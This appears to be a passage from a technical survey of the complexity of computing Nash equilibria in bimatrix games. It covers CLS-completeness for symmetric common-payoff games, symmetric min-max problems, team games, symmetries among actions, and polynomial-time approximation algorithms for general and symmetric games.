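Deciding whether a win-lose game has a uniform equilibrium is NP-complete in general. *NP-hardness of Computing Uniform Nash Equilibria on Planar Bimatrix Games* (2022) shows that finding a uniform equilibrium is still NP-hard for planar games with payoffs other than win-lose ones. Finding any equilibrium, uniform or not, is PPAD-hard even for 3-sparse win-lose games, in whose graphs at most three arrows enter each point and at most three leave it.

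### Known results by class

| Class of games | Best algorithm or hardness result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 (zero-sum) | Polynomial, by linear programming | Von Neumann and Dantzig |
| Rank 1 | Polynomial, by bisection | Adsul and colleagues |
| Rank 2 | PPAD-hardness claimed, but no published proof known | Chen and Paparas, cited by Adsul and colleagues |
| Rank 3 or more | PPAD-hard | Mehta |
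| Symmetric, rank 1 (symmetric equilibrium) | Polynomial, by bisection | Mehta and colleagues |
| Symmetric, rank 2 to 5 (symmetric equilibrium) | Left open | Mehta and colleagues |
| Symmetric, rank 6 or more (symmetric equilibrium) | PPAD-hard | Mehta |
| A or B of constant rank | Polynomial | Garg and colleagues |
| Win-lose | PPAD-hard | Abbott, Kane and Valiant |
| Win-lose, 2-sparse | Polynomial | Two independent groups, cited by Batziou and colleagues |
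| Win-lose, 3-sparse | PPAD-hard | Batziou and colleagues |
| Win-lose, planar | Polynomial, with a uniform equilibrium | Addario-Berry, Olver and Vetta |

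## Common-payoff games and games with known symmetries among actions

In a common-payoff game, where A = B, we can find an equilibrium by choosing the cell with the largest payoff, because neither player can do better than that. But if the game is also symmetric and we want an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

The simplest example is A = B = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], in which both players earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Both outcomes with a payoff of 1 are equilibria, but they are asymmetric because the players choose different actions. If each player chooses the first action with probability p, the first action yields 1 − p on average and the second yields p. The only symmetric equilibrium therefore has p = 1/2. The players then choose different actions half the time, so each earns 1/2 on average.

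If the payoffs are not common, finding a symmetric equilibrium can be PPAD-hard even when an asymmetric one is obvious. Tewolde and colleagues start with any symmetric game (A, Aᵀ) with payoffs between 0 and 1 and add one strategy. If both players choose the new strategy, each gets −10, and if only one does, both get 2. Any outcome in which one player chooses the new strategy and the other chooses an old one is therefore an equilibrium.

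In a symmetric equilibrium, however, the players must mix old and new strategies. If they always chose the new strategy, either could gain by switching to an old one, and if they never chose it, either could gain by switching to it. The probabilities of the old strategies, rescaled to sum to 1, must form a symmetric equilibrium of the original game, which is PPAD-hard to find. For A = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], the symmetric equilibrium strategy is (1/9, 4/9, 4/9), with the new strategy's probability listed first, and each player's payoff is 2/3 instead of 2.

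### Symmetric equilibria as stationary points

Suppose A = Aᵀ and both players use the mixed strategy x. Each then receives xᵀAx, which changes at the rate 2(Ax)_i as x_i increases. Moving a little probability from one strategy to another therefore raises the payoff to first order exactly when the second strategy has a larger value of (Ax)_i. No such move is possible exactly when every strategy in the support of x has the largest value of (Ax)_i, which is also the condition for (x, x) to be an equilibrium.

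Optimisation theorists call such stationary points Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points. Ghosh and Hollender credit McLennan and Tourky with observing that the symmetric equilibria of a symmetric common-payoff game are the KKT points of xᵀAx, and extend this to approximate equilibria. The observation requires A = Aᵀ, because for other matrices the rate of change of xᵀAx with respect to x_i is ((A + Aᵀ)x)_i, which also includes the effect on the other player's payoff.

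A KKT point does not have to be a maximum. In the earlier game with A = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], the common payoff p² + (1 − p)² is smallest at the symmetric equilibrium p = 1/2.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, showed that any local maximum among symmetric strategies is an equilibrium, for any number of players. But the players may still gain if they change strategies simultaneously and in different ways. With A = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], the best symmetric strategy is p = 1/2. If one player raises p by d and the other lowers it by d, the common payoff rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + 2d².

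Because the symmetric equilibria are KKT points, we can look for one by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts x in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. If the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this finds an ε-approximate symmetric equilibrium in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, because each step raises the payoff by a noticeable amount while the regret is above ε, and the total increase cannot exceed 1. For general games, this approximation problem is PPAD-hard even when ε = 1/n. But finding an exact equilibrium requires an exponentially small ε, and gradient ascent may then take exponentially many steps.

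### PLS and CLS

Gradient ascent must stop because the payoff cannot rise forever. The class PLS, for "polynomial local search", contains search problems that are guaranteed to have a solution for a similar reason. The input to its standard problem is a pair of circuits. Given any n-bit string v, one circuit computes a value V(v) and the other proposes a new string S(v). The task is to find a v for which the proposed move does not lower the value, meaning V(S(v)) ≥ V(v). A solution always exists because the value cannot keep falling when there are only finitely many strings, but a search may visit exponentially many strings before it finds one that is a solution.

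Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined CLS in 2011 for continuous versions of this problem, which belong to both PPAD and PLS. They conjectured that CLS did not contain every problem that is in both classes. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020), Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues disproved this by showing that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS. They also proved that finding a point where gradient descent stops is complete for this class, even for functions on a square.

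To prove this, Fearnley and colleagues draw an End of the Line graph in the square. They number the vertices and define a function that falls along edges leading to a higher number and rises along edges leading to a lower one. Gradient descent can stop at the ends of paths, which are solutions to the PPAD problem, or where a path changes from falling to rising or the reverse. At each such change, they insert a "labyrinth" that encodes a PLS problem, and gradient descent can stop there only at a solution to that problem. Any stopping point therefore gives a solution to either the PPAD problem or the PLS problem.

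The result helps explain why finding a symmetric equilibrium of a common-payoff game is unlikely to be PPAD-hard. If it were, every PPAD problem would reduce to a problem in PLS, so PPAD would be contained in PLS. Most complexity theorists doubt this, partly because there are oracles relative to which neither class contains the other.

But CLS-complete problems are probably not easy either. Suppose we have two instances, one from a PPAD-complete problem and the other from a PLS-complete one, and need to solve only one of them. This task is in both classes, so a polynomial-time algorithm for CLS would always solve at least one of the two. Ghosh and Hollender also point out that the cryptographic evidence that PPAD is hard applies to CLS.

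### Why symmetric common-payoff games are CLS-complete

Ghosh and Hollender start their proof from a theorem in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (2023), which states that finding a KKT point of a quadratic function is CLS-complete when each of its n variables must lie between 0 and 1. In a game, the variables are probabilities, which only have to be nonnegative and sum to 1, so Ghosh and Hollender need to replace the n separate upper limits with a single condition on the sum.

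They add a partner y_i for each variable x_i and one spare variable z. All 2n + 1 variables must be nonnegative and sum to 2n. The new problem is to find a KKT point when minimising

f(x) + (K/2) Σ (x_i + y_i − 1)²

for some large K. The second term is a penalty that pushes each x_i + y_i towards 1. Since y_i cannot be negative, this stops x_i from going far above 1.

At a KKT point of a minimisation problem with a fixed sum, all positive variables have the same derivative, and no variable has a smaller one. The spare variable z does not appear in the objective, so its derivative is 0. If some x_i + y_i were 2 or more, the penalty would give a positive variable a large derivative, and we could lower the objective by shifting some of that variable's value to z. So every x_i + y_i is below 2, which means z is positive and the common derivative is 0.

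If y_i is positive, the derivative with respect to y_i, K(x_i + y_i − 1), must be 0. The penalty then has no effect on the condition for x_i, which is the same as in the original problem. If y_i is 0, x_i must be at least 1, because otherwise the derivative with respect to y_i would be negative. The derivative of f with respect to x_i must also cancel the penalty's derivative, K(x_i − 1), so it cannot be positive, as required for a variable at its upper limit of 1. Because K is large, x_i can be only slightly above 1, and rounding it down to 1 gives an approximate KKT point of the original problem.

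The payoff xᵀAx contains only products of two variables, while the objective also has linear terms and constants. Since the variables sum to 2n, their sum divided by 2n equals 1. We can therefore multiply each linear term by this quotient, and each constant by its square, to make every term quadratic without changing the objective's value. Negating the objective then turns the minimisation problem into a common-payoff game.

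For example, suppose we want to minimise f(x) = −x for x between 0 and 1. The answer is x = 1. With K = 100, the construction gives a game that we can rescale to

A = B = [[2, 1, 101], [1, 0, 100], [101, 100, 0]],

where the strategies correspond to x, y and z. The only symmetric equilibrium strategy is (0.505, 0, 0.495). Here the variables have to sum to 2, so we double the probabilities and get x = 1.01, which rounds down to 1. The largest payoff, 101, immediately gives an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one player always chooses x and the other always chooses z, but the proof only shows how to turn symmetric equilibria into solutions of the original problem.

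According to Ghosh and Hollender, this is the first natural class of bimatrix games whose equilibrium problem seems to be neither PPAD-complete nor solvable in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium also seems to have this intermediate complexity in imitation games (A, I) with A = Aᵀ, even if the equilibrium need not be symmetric, because the imitator's strategy in any equilibrium is a symmetric equilibrium strategy of the common-payoff game. Both payoff matrices of such an imitation game equal their own transposes. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for general games with this property, so requiring one matrix to be the identity makes the problem easier.

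Tewolde and colleagues independently proved CLS-hardness for symmetric common-payoff games with five players. Their proof uses a similarity between identical players and a single player who forgets having faced the same decision before: in both cases, the same probabilities must apply to every decision. Their hardness result needs more players, but they also showed that the problem is in CLS for any number of players and any given set of symmetries.

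With many players, finding an equilibrium of a common-payoff game can be hard even if the equilibrium does not have to be symmetric. In a network coordination game, each player plays a common-payoff game with every neighbour and receives the sum of the payoffs. The combination of actions with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium, but n players with two actions each have 2ⁿ combinations, too many to check. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved that finding any equilibrium of these games is CLS-complete. This problem corresponds to finding a KKT point of a quadratic function without squared variables. The earlier hardness proof for quadratic functions depended on squared terms, which in xᵀAx come from outcomes where both players choose the same action.

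### Symmetric min-max problems

A min-max problem generalises a zero-sum game. One player chooses x to minimise a function f(x, y), and the other chooses y to maximise it. A first-order equilibrium is a pair (x, y) at which neither player can improve f to first order by slightly changing their own strategy. The problem is symmetric if both players have the same strategy set and f(x, y) = −f(y, x).

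Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that finding a symmetric first-order equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if f is quadratic. The reduction is short. Take any symmetric game (R, Rᵀ) and let S = (R + Rᵀ)/2 and C = (R − Rᵀ)/2, so that R = S + C, S = Sᵀ and C = −Cᵀ. Then define

f(x, y) = ½yᵀSy − ½xᵀSx + yᵀCx.

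The partial derivative of f with respect to y_i is (Sy + Cx)_i. If x = y, this is (Ry)_i, the payoff from strategy i against y in the original game, so a symmetric pair (y, y) is a first-order equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of (R, Rᵀ).

The matrix S represents the players' common interests, and C represents their conflict. If S = 0, the quadratic terms vanish, as they did for symmetric zero-sum games, and linear programming solves the problem. If C = 0, f is the difference between a function of y and the same function of x, so each player separately faces the CLS-complete problem above. Unless PPAD is contained in PLS, the problem can be PPAD-hard only for games where S and C are both nonzero.

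| Type of symmetric game | Finding any equilibrium | Finding a symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum (S = 0) | Polynomial, by linear programming | Polynomial, by linear programming |
| Common-payoff (C = 0) | Find the largest payoff in the table | CLS-complete |
| General | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

For chicken, S = [[0, 0], [0, −10]] and C = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. With S alone, both drivers swerve in the only symmetric equilibrium, because their only common interest is to avoid a crash. With C alone, both drive straight. With S + C, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 in the symmetric equilibrium.

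The reduction also limits simple learning algorithms in which both players start from the same strategy, follow the same deterministic rule and update at the same time, as in the usual form of gradient descent–ascent. In a symmetric min-max problem, these algorithms keep the two players' strategies equal. If such an algorithm always found a first-order equilibrium to within 1/nᶜ in polynomial time, for some constant c, it would solve a PPAD-complete problem. Algorithms in which the players take turns updating can avoid this limit.

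A symmetric min-max problem may also have first-order equilibria in which the players use different strategies. Finding one, even approximately, is FNP-hard, the usual term for NP-hardness of search problems. If C = 0, each player can independently choose any KKT point of the same function, so an asymmetric solution exists exactly when the common-payoff game has at least two symmetric equilibria.

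McLennan and Tourky had already shown that deciding this is NP-hard. In their game, both players choose vertices of a graph, and each gets 0 if the vertices are neighbours, −1 if they are the same and −2 otherwise. If both players use the same mixed strategy, the most they can get is −1/m, where m is the size of the largest clique. To test whether the graph has a clique of size k, McLennan and Tourky add a strategy that pays −1/k if both players choose it and halfway between −1/(k − 1) and −1/k if only one does. Both players choosing this extra strategy is always an equilibrium. If all cliques are smaller than k, players who use the same mixture of vertices get at most −1/(k − 1), so they prefer the extra strategy and there is no other symmetric equilibrium. If there is a clique of size k, both players mixing evenly over it is a second symmetric equilibrium.

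Min-max problems remain hard when asymmetric solutions are allowed. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding any first-order equilibrium, symmetric or not, is PPAD-hard, even when each player's choice puts no limits on the other's. Many earlier proofs about equilibria make one player imitate another. This is hard to arrange in a min-max problem, because if one player wants the two strategies to be close, the other wants them to be far apart. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction combines Pure-Circuit with a second PPAD-hard problem. The circuit's gates can fail, but only at points that solve the second problem.

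### Teams with opponents

In a team game, players on the same team choose their actions independently but always receive the same payoff, and the other team loses what they win. If a team of two faces a single opponent, the opponent can force the teammates to play almost the same strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) used this to prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of such three-player games is CLS-complete when the allowed error can be exponentially small.

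The proof starts from a symmetric common-payoff game with n strategies, played by the two teammates. The opponent can either take a fixed bonus or bet that one particular teammate uses a particular strategy more often than the other does. A bet earns more than the bonus only if the two probabilities differ by more than a small number ε. If the teammates' strategies were very different, the opponent would bet, and either teammate could make every bet worthless by copying the other. In equilibrium, the teammates therefore play nearly the same strategy and the opponent almost always takes the bonus. The opponent then has little effect on the teammates' choices, and their shared strategy is an approximate symmetric equilibrium of the common-payoff game.

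Adding a second opponent makes the problem even harder, assuming PPAD is not contained in PLS. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that solving games between two teams of two is PPAD-complete, even if the allowed regret is only polynomially small. Their proof simulates Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction. They also proved that finding a first-order equilibrium of a quadratic min-max problem is PPAD-complete, without requiring symmetry.

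### Symmetries among actions

A symmetry can also relabel actions. An orbit is a set of actions that a game's symmetries can map to one another. An equilibrium that respects the symmetries gives every action in an orbit the same probability, so we can describe it with one probability per orbit instead of one per action.

In rock-paper-scissors, rotating the actions and exchanging the players puts all six actions, three for each player, in a single orbit, so it is an equilibrium for both players to play each action with probability 1/3. Tewolde and colleagues describe a version with any number of players and any number of actions arranged in a cycle. Each player's payoff is the number of players they beat minus the number who beat them. This game also has only one orbit, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to mix evenly over all the actions.

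Tewolde and colleagues also give an example with two orbits. Two players each choose a colour. If they both choose red, each gets 10, if they both choose yellow, both blue or both green, each gets 12, and otherwise they get nothing. Yellow, blue and green are interchangeable, so a strategy that respects the symmetries consists of a probability r for red and (1 − r)/3 for each of the others. The expected payoff is

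10r² + 4(1 − r)²,

which is largest when both players always choose red. There are equilibria that pay 12, but the players would have to agree on one of three colours that the rules do not distinguish.

The same idea works for any two-player game if we know the orbits. All actions in an orbit have the same expected payoff against a strategy that respects the symmetries, so we can guess which orbits the players use and check each guess in polynomial time with a linear program. With w orbits, there are about 2ʷ guesses, so the method runs in polynomial time if the number of orbits stays fixed as the game grows.

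A few symmetries are usually not enough to make the search for an equilibrium manageable. If 100 strategies form 50 interchangeable pairs, the number of sets to consider falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰, which is still about 10¹⁵. Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is PPAD-complete in general. The problem is PPAD-hard because the only given symmetry may be the trivial one, which leaves everything unchanged, or one that just exchanges the players. The problem is in PPAD because Nash's rule for adjusting strategies turns any strategies that respect the symmetries into others that do. Requiring an equilibrium to respect symmetries therefore does not increase the worst-case complexity, although it can make an individual game harder to solve, as the example with the added strategy shows.

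We may also have to find the symmetries first. Checking whether B = Aᵀ only requires comparing two tables, but a symmetry that relabels actions could be any of a huge number of permutations. Deciding whether a game has a nontrivial symmetry is as hard as deciding whether a graph has one. To show this, Tewolde and colleagues turn a graph into a two-player game in which each action is a vertex and the payoffs depend only on whether the players choose the same vertex, neighbouring vertices or neither. Relabellings that preserve the payoffs then correspond to relabellings that preserve the graph.

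Finding all the symmetries of a game is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. Tewolde and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem was known, though it is widely believed not to be NP-hard. The best algorithm they cite, by László Babai, is much faster than exponential. Finding symmetries therefore seems easier than finding equilibria. Some symmetries are easy to find, such as duplicate actions of one player and symmetries that exchange players without renumbering their actions.

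These hardness results apply even to two-player zero-sum games. But as we saw, convex optimisation can find an equilibrium that respects all the symmetries of a zero-sum game without identifying any of them.

Symmetry between players helps much more when there are many players with few actions each. With 1,000 players and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of actions. But if the players are interchangeable, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many of the other 999 choose each action, so a short table can describe the game. In a symmetric equilibrium, the only unknowns are the probabilities of the two actions. *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium* reports that Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed how to find a symmetric equilibrium of an N-player game in polynomial time if the number of actions grows no faster than log N/log log N.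 Their method solves a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with one unknown per action. In a two-player game, symmetry between the players can at most halve the number of unknowns, and many unknowns can remain because a large two-player game must have many actions.

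## Approximate equilibria: what polynomial-time algorithms achieve with and without symmetry

Finding an equilibrium with a regret of 1/n is PPAD-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm might still guarantee a larger regret that stays constant as the game grows. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best guarantees so far are about 0.309 for general games and 0.293 for symmetric games, both from autumn 2026.

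### Sampling from an equilibrium

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that every game has an approximate equilibrium in which the players use few strategies. Let (x, y) be an exact equilibrium of an n×n game. They draw k rows at random according to x and define x′ as the strategy that plays each row with probability equal to its share of the k draws. They define y′ in the same way by drawing k columns according to y.

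The payoff of row i against y′ is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, whose expected value is (Ay)_i. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average misses this value by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). There are n such averages for the rows and n for the columns, so the probability that at least one of them is that far off is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2). This is less than 1 if

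k > 2 ln(4n)/ε²,

so for such k there must be a sample in which all the averages are within ε/2 of their expected values.

That sample is an ε-approximate equilibrium. Every row in the support of x′ is also in the support of x, so it is a best response to y. When the column player switches from y to y′, the payoffs of these rows fall by at most ε/2 and those of the other rows rise by at most ε/2, so no row can be more than ε better than a row in the support of x′. The same is true for the columns.

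With a million strategies per player and ε = 0.1, 3,041 draws are enough. With a trillion strategies, 5,804 are enough.

An algorithm can try every possible sample and calculate the regrets without knowing an equilibrium in advance. There are at most n²ᵏ pairs of samples, so the search takes time n^O(log n/ε²). This is much faster than exponential time, but it isn't polynomial because the exponent grows with log n. In a symmetric game, both players can use the same sample from a symmetric equilibrium, which leaves at most nᵏ candidates. This roughly halves the exponent, but the search is still not polynomial. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that the search is essentially optimal for some small constant ε, assuming ETH for PPAD. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger values of ε.

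### Guarantees from a few pure strategies

The simplest method guarantees a regret of at most 3/4. Each player mixes equally between their strategies in two cells, the one with the row player's highest payoff and the one with the column player's highest payoff. Each cell is then played with probability at least 1/4, so each player earns at least a quarter of their highest possible payoff.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Christos Papadimitriou improved this to 1/2 in 2006, using only three pure strategies:

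1. Choose any row i.
2. Let j be the column player's best response to i.
3. Let k be the row player's best response to j.

The column player plays j, and the row player plays i and k with probability 1/2 each. The row player's regret is at most 1/2, because k is a best response to j and the row player plays i instead only half the time. The column player has no regret when the row player plays i, because j is a best response to i, and has regret of at most 1 when the row player plays k, so the column player's average regret is also at most 1/2.

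In the running example, with payoffs rescaled to A = [[1, 0], [0, 1/2]] and B = [[0, 1/2], [1, 0]], suppose the row player starts with top. The column player's best response is right, and the row player's best response to right is bottom. If the row player plays top and bottom with probability 1/2 each and the column player plays right, each player has a regret of 1/4.

Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou point out in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* that guaranteeing a regret below 1/2 requires supports larger than about log n. One example is a large n × n game in which the row player's payoffs are random 0s and 1s, and the column player gets 1 minus the row player's payoff. If both players use far fewer than log n strategies, each almost certainly has a strategy that earns 1 against everything the other plays. But their payoffs add up to 1, so one of them earns at most 1/2 and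 has a regret of at least 1/2. This game is easy to solve by linear programming, since subtracting 1/2 from every payoff makes it zero-sum, but its equilibria have larger supports.

### Starting from a zero-sum game

Daskalakis and colleagues achieved an approximation of (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382, in 2007 by combining sampling with linear programming. Soon afterwards, Bosse, Byrka and Markakis achieved the same approximation more simply in *New Algorithms for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*. Their algorithm starts by solving a zero-sum game in which the row player's payoff is A − B, the difference between the two players' original payoffs.

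Let (x, y) be an equilibrium of this zero-sum game, and suppose the row player has the larger regret g in the original game. Let r be the row player's best response to y in the original game. Switching from x to r raises the row player's payoff by g, but it can't raise the difference A − B, because x is already a best response to y in the zero-sum game. The column player's payoff must therefore rise by at least g, so the column player earns at least g at (r, y) and has a regret of at most 1 − g.

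To reduce this regret further, the column player can move a fraction δ of the probability from y to a best response to r. The column player's regret is then at most (1 − δ)(1 − g), and the row player's is at most δ because r is a best response to y. Setting δ = (1 − g)/(2 − g) makes both bounds equal to δ. We keep (x, y) when g is small and use the new pair when g is large. The worst case is g = (1 − g)/(2 − g), which gives g = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382. A more careful choice of the mixture lowers the guarantee to 0.36392.

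### Descending on the larger regret

In *An Optimization Approach for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Tsaknakis and Spirakis treated the problem as minimising a function f(x, y), the larger of the two players' regrets at the strategy pair (x, y). Their algorithm repeatedly changes both strategies a little to reduce f.

The algorithm first makes the two regrets equal. If the row player's regret is larger, for example, it moves x towards a best response to y. Moving all the way would reduce that regret to zero, so the algorithm stops at the point where the two regrets are equal and lower than the original f. A linear program then finds the pair (x′, y′) towards which a small move reduces f fastest. The algorithm takes a small step towards that pair and repeats both stages until no direction reduces f noticeably.

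Such a stationary point need not be close to an equilibrium, but the dual of the linear program then provides useful information. It gives a strategy w that mixes best responses to y, a strategy z that mixes best responses to x, and a weight ρ between 0 and 1. Ignoring small errors, every x′ and y′ satisfy

f ≤ ρ(wᵀAy′ − xᵀAy′ − x′ᵀAy + xᵀAy) + (1 − ρ)(x′ᵀBz − x′ᵀBy − xᵀBy′ + xᵀBy).

Setting x′ = x and y′ = z in this inequality gives f ≤ ρλ, where λ = wᵀAz − xᵀAz is the row player's gain from playing w instead of x against z. Setting x′ = w and y′ = y gives f ≤ (1 − ρ)μ, where μ = wᵀBz − wᵀBy is the column player's gain from playing z instead of y against w. Since λ and μ are at most 1, and either ρ or 1 − ρ is at most 1/2, f is at most 1/2.

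If f is close to 1/2, however, both λ and μ must be close to 1. The row player then earns at least λ at (w, z) and the column player at least μ, so their regrets are at most 1 − λ and 1 − μ, which are both small. If λ = μ, the stationary point has a regret of at most λ/2 and (w, z) has a regret of at most 1 − λ. The better of the two has a regret of at most 1/3, because the two bounds meet at 1/3 when λ = 2/3.

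The case where λ and μ differ is harder. If λ is larger, the column player's regret at (w, z) may be too high. Tsaknakis and Spirakis let the row player use w with probability p and x otherwise. This helps the column player, because z is a best response to x, but it can hurt the row player. The column player's regret is now at most p(1 − μ) and the row player's is at most 1 − pλ. Choosing p to make these equal gives

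(1 − μ)/(1 + λ − μ).

The stationary point has regret at most λμ/(λ + μ). The worst case is λ ≈ 0.813 and μ ≈ 0.583, where both bounds are about 0.3393. Because the algorithm only finds an approximate stationary point, its guarantee is 0.3393 + δ for any δ > 0, and it takes longer for smaller δ.

This was the record for general games for about 15 years. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) reduced it to 1/3 + δ by using more strategies in the difficult cases, such as the row player's best response to an equal mixture of y and z.

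### Below 1/3 for general games

The 2022 algorithm does no better than 1/3 on some games, so a more careful analysis could not have improved its guarantee. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) changes the algorithm and reaches about 0.30954 + δ. The new algorithm keeps the descent but uses linear programs instead of best responses to construct further strategies.

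If we fix the row player's strategy, a linear program can find the column strategy that makes the larger regret as small as possible. The column player's best possible payoff is then a constant, and the row player's regret is the maximum of several linear functions. The dual of this program gives a new row strategy. Li and Li use these programs as follows:

1. Find a stationary point (x, y) and the dual strategies w and z.
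2. Fix the row player's strategy at w and find the best column strategy. Separately, fix the column player's strategy at z and find the best row strategy. This gives two candidate pairs, and the dual programs give new strategies w₁ and z₁.
3. Do the same with w₁ and z₁, which gives two more candidates.
4. Mix x with w and y with z in the proportions that make the larger regret as small as possible, up to a small error. This gives a fifth candidate.
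5. Return the candidate with the smallest larger regret.

The dual of each linear program gives an inequality that involves both players' payoffs, while a best response only compares one player's strategies against a fixed opponent. We can also apply this inequality to strategies from other steps. In the proof, Li and Li suppose that all five candidates have regret above some number r. The inequalities then reduce to a finite list of conditions on a few numbers, and these conditions contradict each other if r is above about 0.30954.

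The method builds on LegoNE, a framework that automates the analysis of such algorithms. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) reports that LegoNE and a language model were also used to discover an algorithm for three-player games with a guarantee of 1/2 + δ. It adds that a later paper lowered the two-player record slightly, to about 0.30919.

### Descent in symmetric games

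For symmetric games, Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2011), in *Approximability of Symmetric Bimatrix Games and Related Experiments*, had reached 1/3 + δ eleven years before anyone did so for general games. The descent argument shows why symmetry makes 1/3 easier to reach. If both players start from the same strategy p and always make the same change, their regrets stay equal. At a stationary point, there is a mixture w of best responses to p such that every p′ satisfies

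Reg(p) ≤ wᵀAp′ − pᵀAp′ − p′ᵀAp + pᵀAp.

Set p′ = w. Since wᵀAp − pᵀAp is Reg(p), we can move these terms to the left and get

2 Reg(p) ≤ wᵀAw − pᵀAw ≤ wᵀAw.

If both players use w, each earns at least 2 Reg(p), so Reg(w) is at most 1 − 2 Reg(p). Therefore either p or w has regret at most 1/3. This is the earlier case λ = μ, so the unequal case, which raised the general guarantee to 0.3393, does not arise.

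### The 2026 algorithm for symmetric games

In October 2026 Ashkan Soleymani, Jaillet and Farina showed how to find a symmetric equilibrium with a regret of at most 1 − 1/√2 + δ, or about 0.2929 + δ. Their algorithm does not use descent. It solves a sequence of zero-sum games, starting with one in which the maximiser chooses two strategies i and j from the original game, the minimiser chooses one strategy k, and the maximiser's payoff is

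A_ik − A_kj.

If the minimiser plays the mixed strategy x, the maximiser's best payoff is the largest entry of Ax minus the smallest entry of xᵀA. The largest entry of Ax is the most anyone can earn against x, and the smallest entry of xᵀA is the least a player using x can earn. A player who uses x against x earns at least this minimum, so the maximiser's best payoff is at least Reg(x).

Let v be the value of this zero-sum game and ε the regret we want to achieve. If v ≤ ε, the minimiser's optimal strategy x achieves it. In a symmetric zero-sum game, v is 0, so x is an exact equilibrium.

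If v is larger than ε, we use the maximiser's optimal strategy instead. Let a be the distribution of i and b the distribution of j under this strategy. Since it earns at least v whatever the minimiser does,

(aᵀA)_k − (Ab)_k ≥ v for every strategy k.

Payoffs are never negative, so a player who uses a earns at least v against every strategy. We can also average the inequality over k, first with the probabilities in a and then with those in b:

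- aᵀAa − aᵀAb ≥ v
- aᵀAb − bᵀAb ≥ v

Adding these gives aᵀAa ≥ 2v, so Reg(a) ≤ 1 − 2v. We again have two candidates, and the other has a regret of at most v, so the better one has a regret of at most 1/3. Finding both takes only one linear program.

A game can be easy even when v is high. For A = [[1, 1/2], [0, 0]], v is 1/2, but the first strategy is always better than the second. The maximiser's optimal strategy has a = (1, 0), which is an exact equilibrium strategy.

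To get below 1/3, the algorithm has to improve a when v and Reg(a) are both above ε. It mixes a with another strategy, which Soleymani, Jaillet and Farina call a repair. Let α be the probability given to the new strategy, and let N be the set of strategies whose payoffs against a are within αε/(1 − α) of the best. The algorithm solves a second zero-sum game, with payoff matrix A, in which both players may use only strategies in N.

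If the value of this game is at least 1 − ε, the row player has a mixture that earns at least 1 − ε against every strategy in N. The mixture uses only strategies in N, so it earns at least 1 − ε against itself. Since no payoff is above 1, its regret is at most ε and the algorithm can stop.

Otherwise, the column player has a mixture q against which no strategy in N earns more than 1 − ε. The algorithm replaces a with

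p = (1 − α)a + αq.

This limits how much a player can earn by deviating. The strategies in N do well against a but earn at most 1 − ε against q. Other strategies might earn 1 against q, but they do worse against a by more than αε/(1 − α). The size of N is chosen so that both kinds of strategy have the same upper bound on their payoff against p.

Players who use p also earn a reasonable amount against each other. When one happens to play q and the other a, the first earns nearly the best payoff against a, because q uses only strategies in N. The second earns at least ε, because a earns at least v against everything. Combining these facts gives

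Reg(p) ≤ 1 − α + α² − 2ε(1 − α).

The right-hand side equals ε when ε = (1 − α + α²)/(3 − 2α). Without repair (α = 0), this is 1/3. Choosing α = (3 − √7)/2 ≈ 0.177 minimizes ε, giving ε = √7/2 − 1 ≈ 0.3229.

### Thirteen repairs

Several small repairs work better than one large one. After each repair, the new strategy still earns at least 1 − α times the previous minimum against every opponent strategy, so the same argument applies to the next repair with a slightly weaker guarantee.

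To reach a regret of 0.3, the algorithm makes up to 13 repairs, with α equal to 1/14, 1/15 and so on down to 1/26. At the start, the regret is at most 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, and the strategy earns at least 0.3 against every opposing strategy. The first repair lowers the bound on the regret to about 0.377. After all 13, the bound is exactly 0.3, and the minimum payoff has halved to 0.15. The weights are chosen so that the final strategy is half the starting strategy a and half an equal mixture of the 13 repair strategies. The algorithm stops early if the regret is at most 0.3 or if one of the restricted games has a value of at least 0.7.

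More generally, suppose there are K repairs with weights 1/m, 1/(m + 1) and so on. If K grows and m/K approaches a constant c, the guarantee approaches

(2c² + 2c + 1)/(6c² + 8c + 3).

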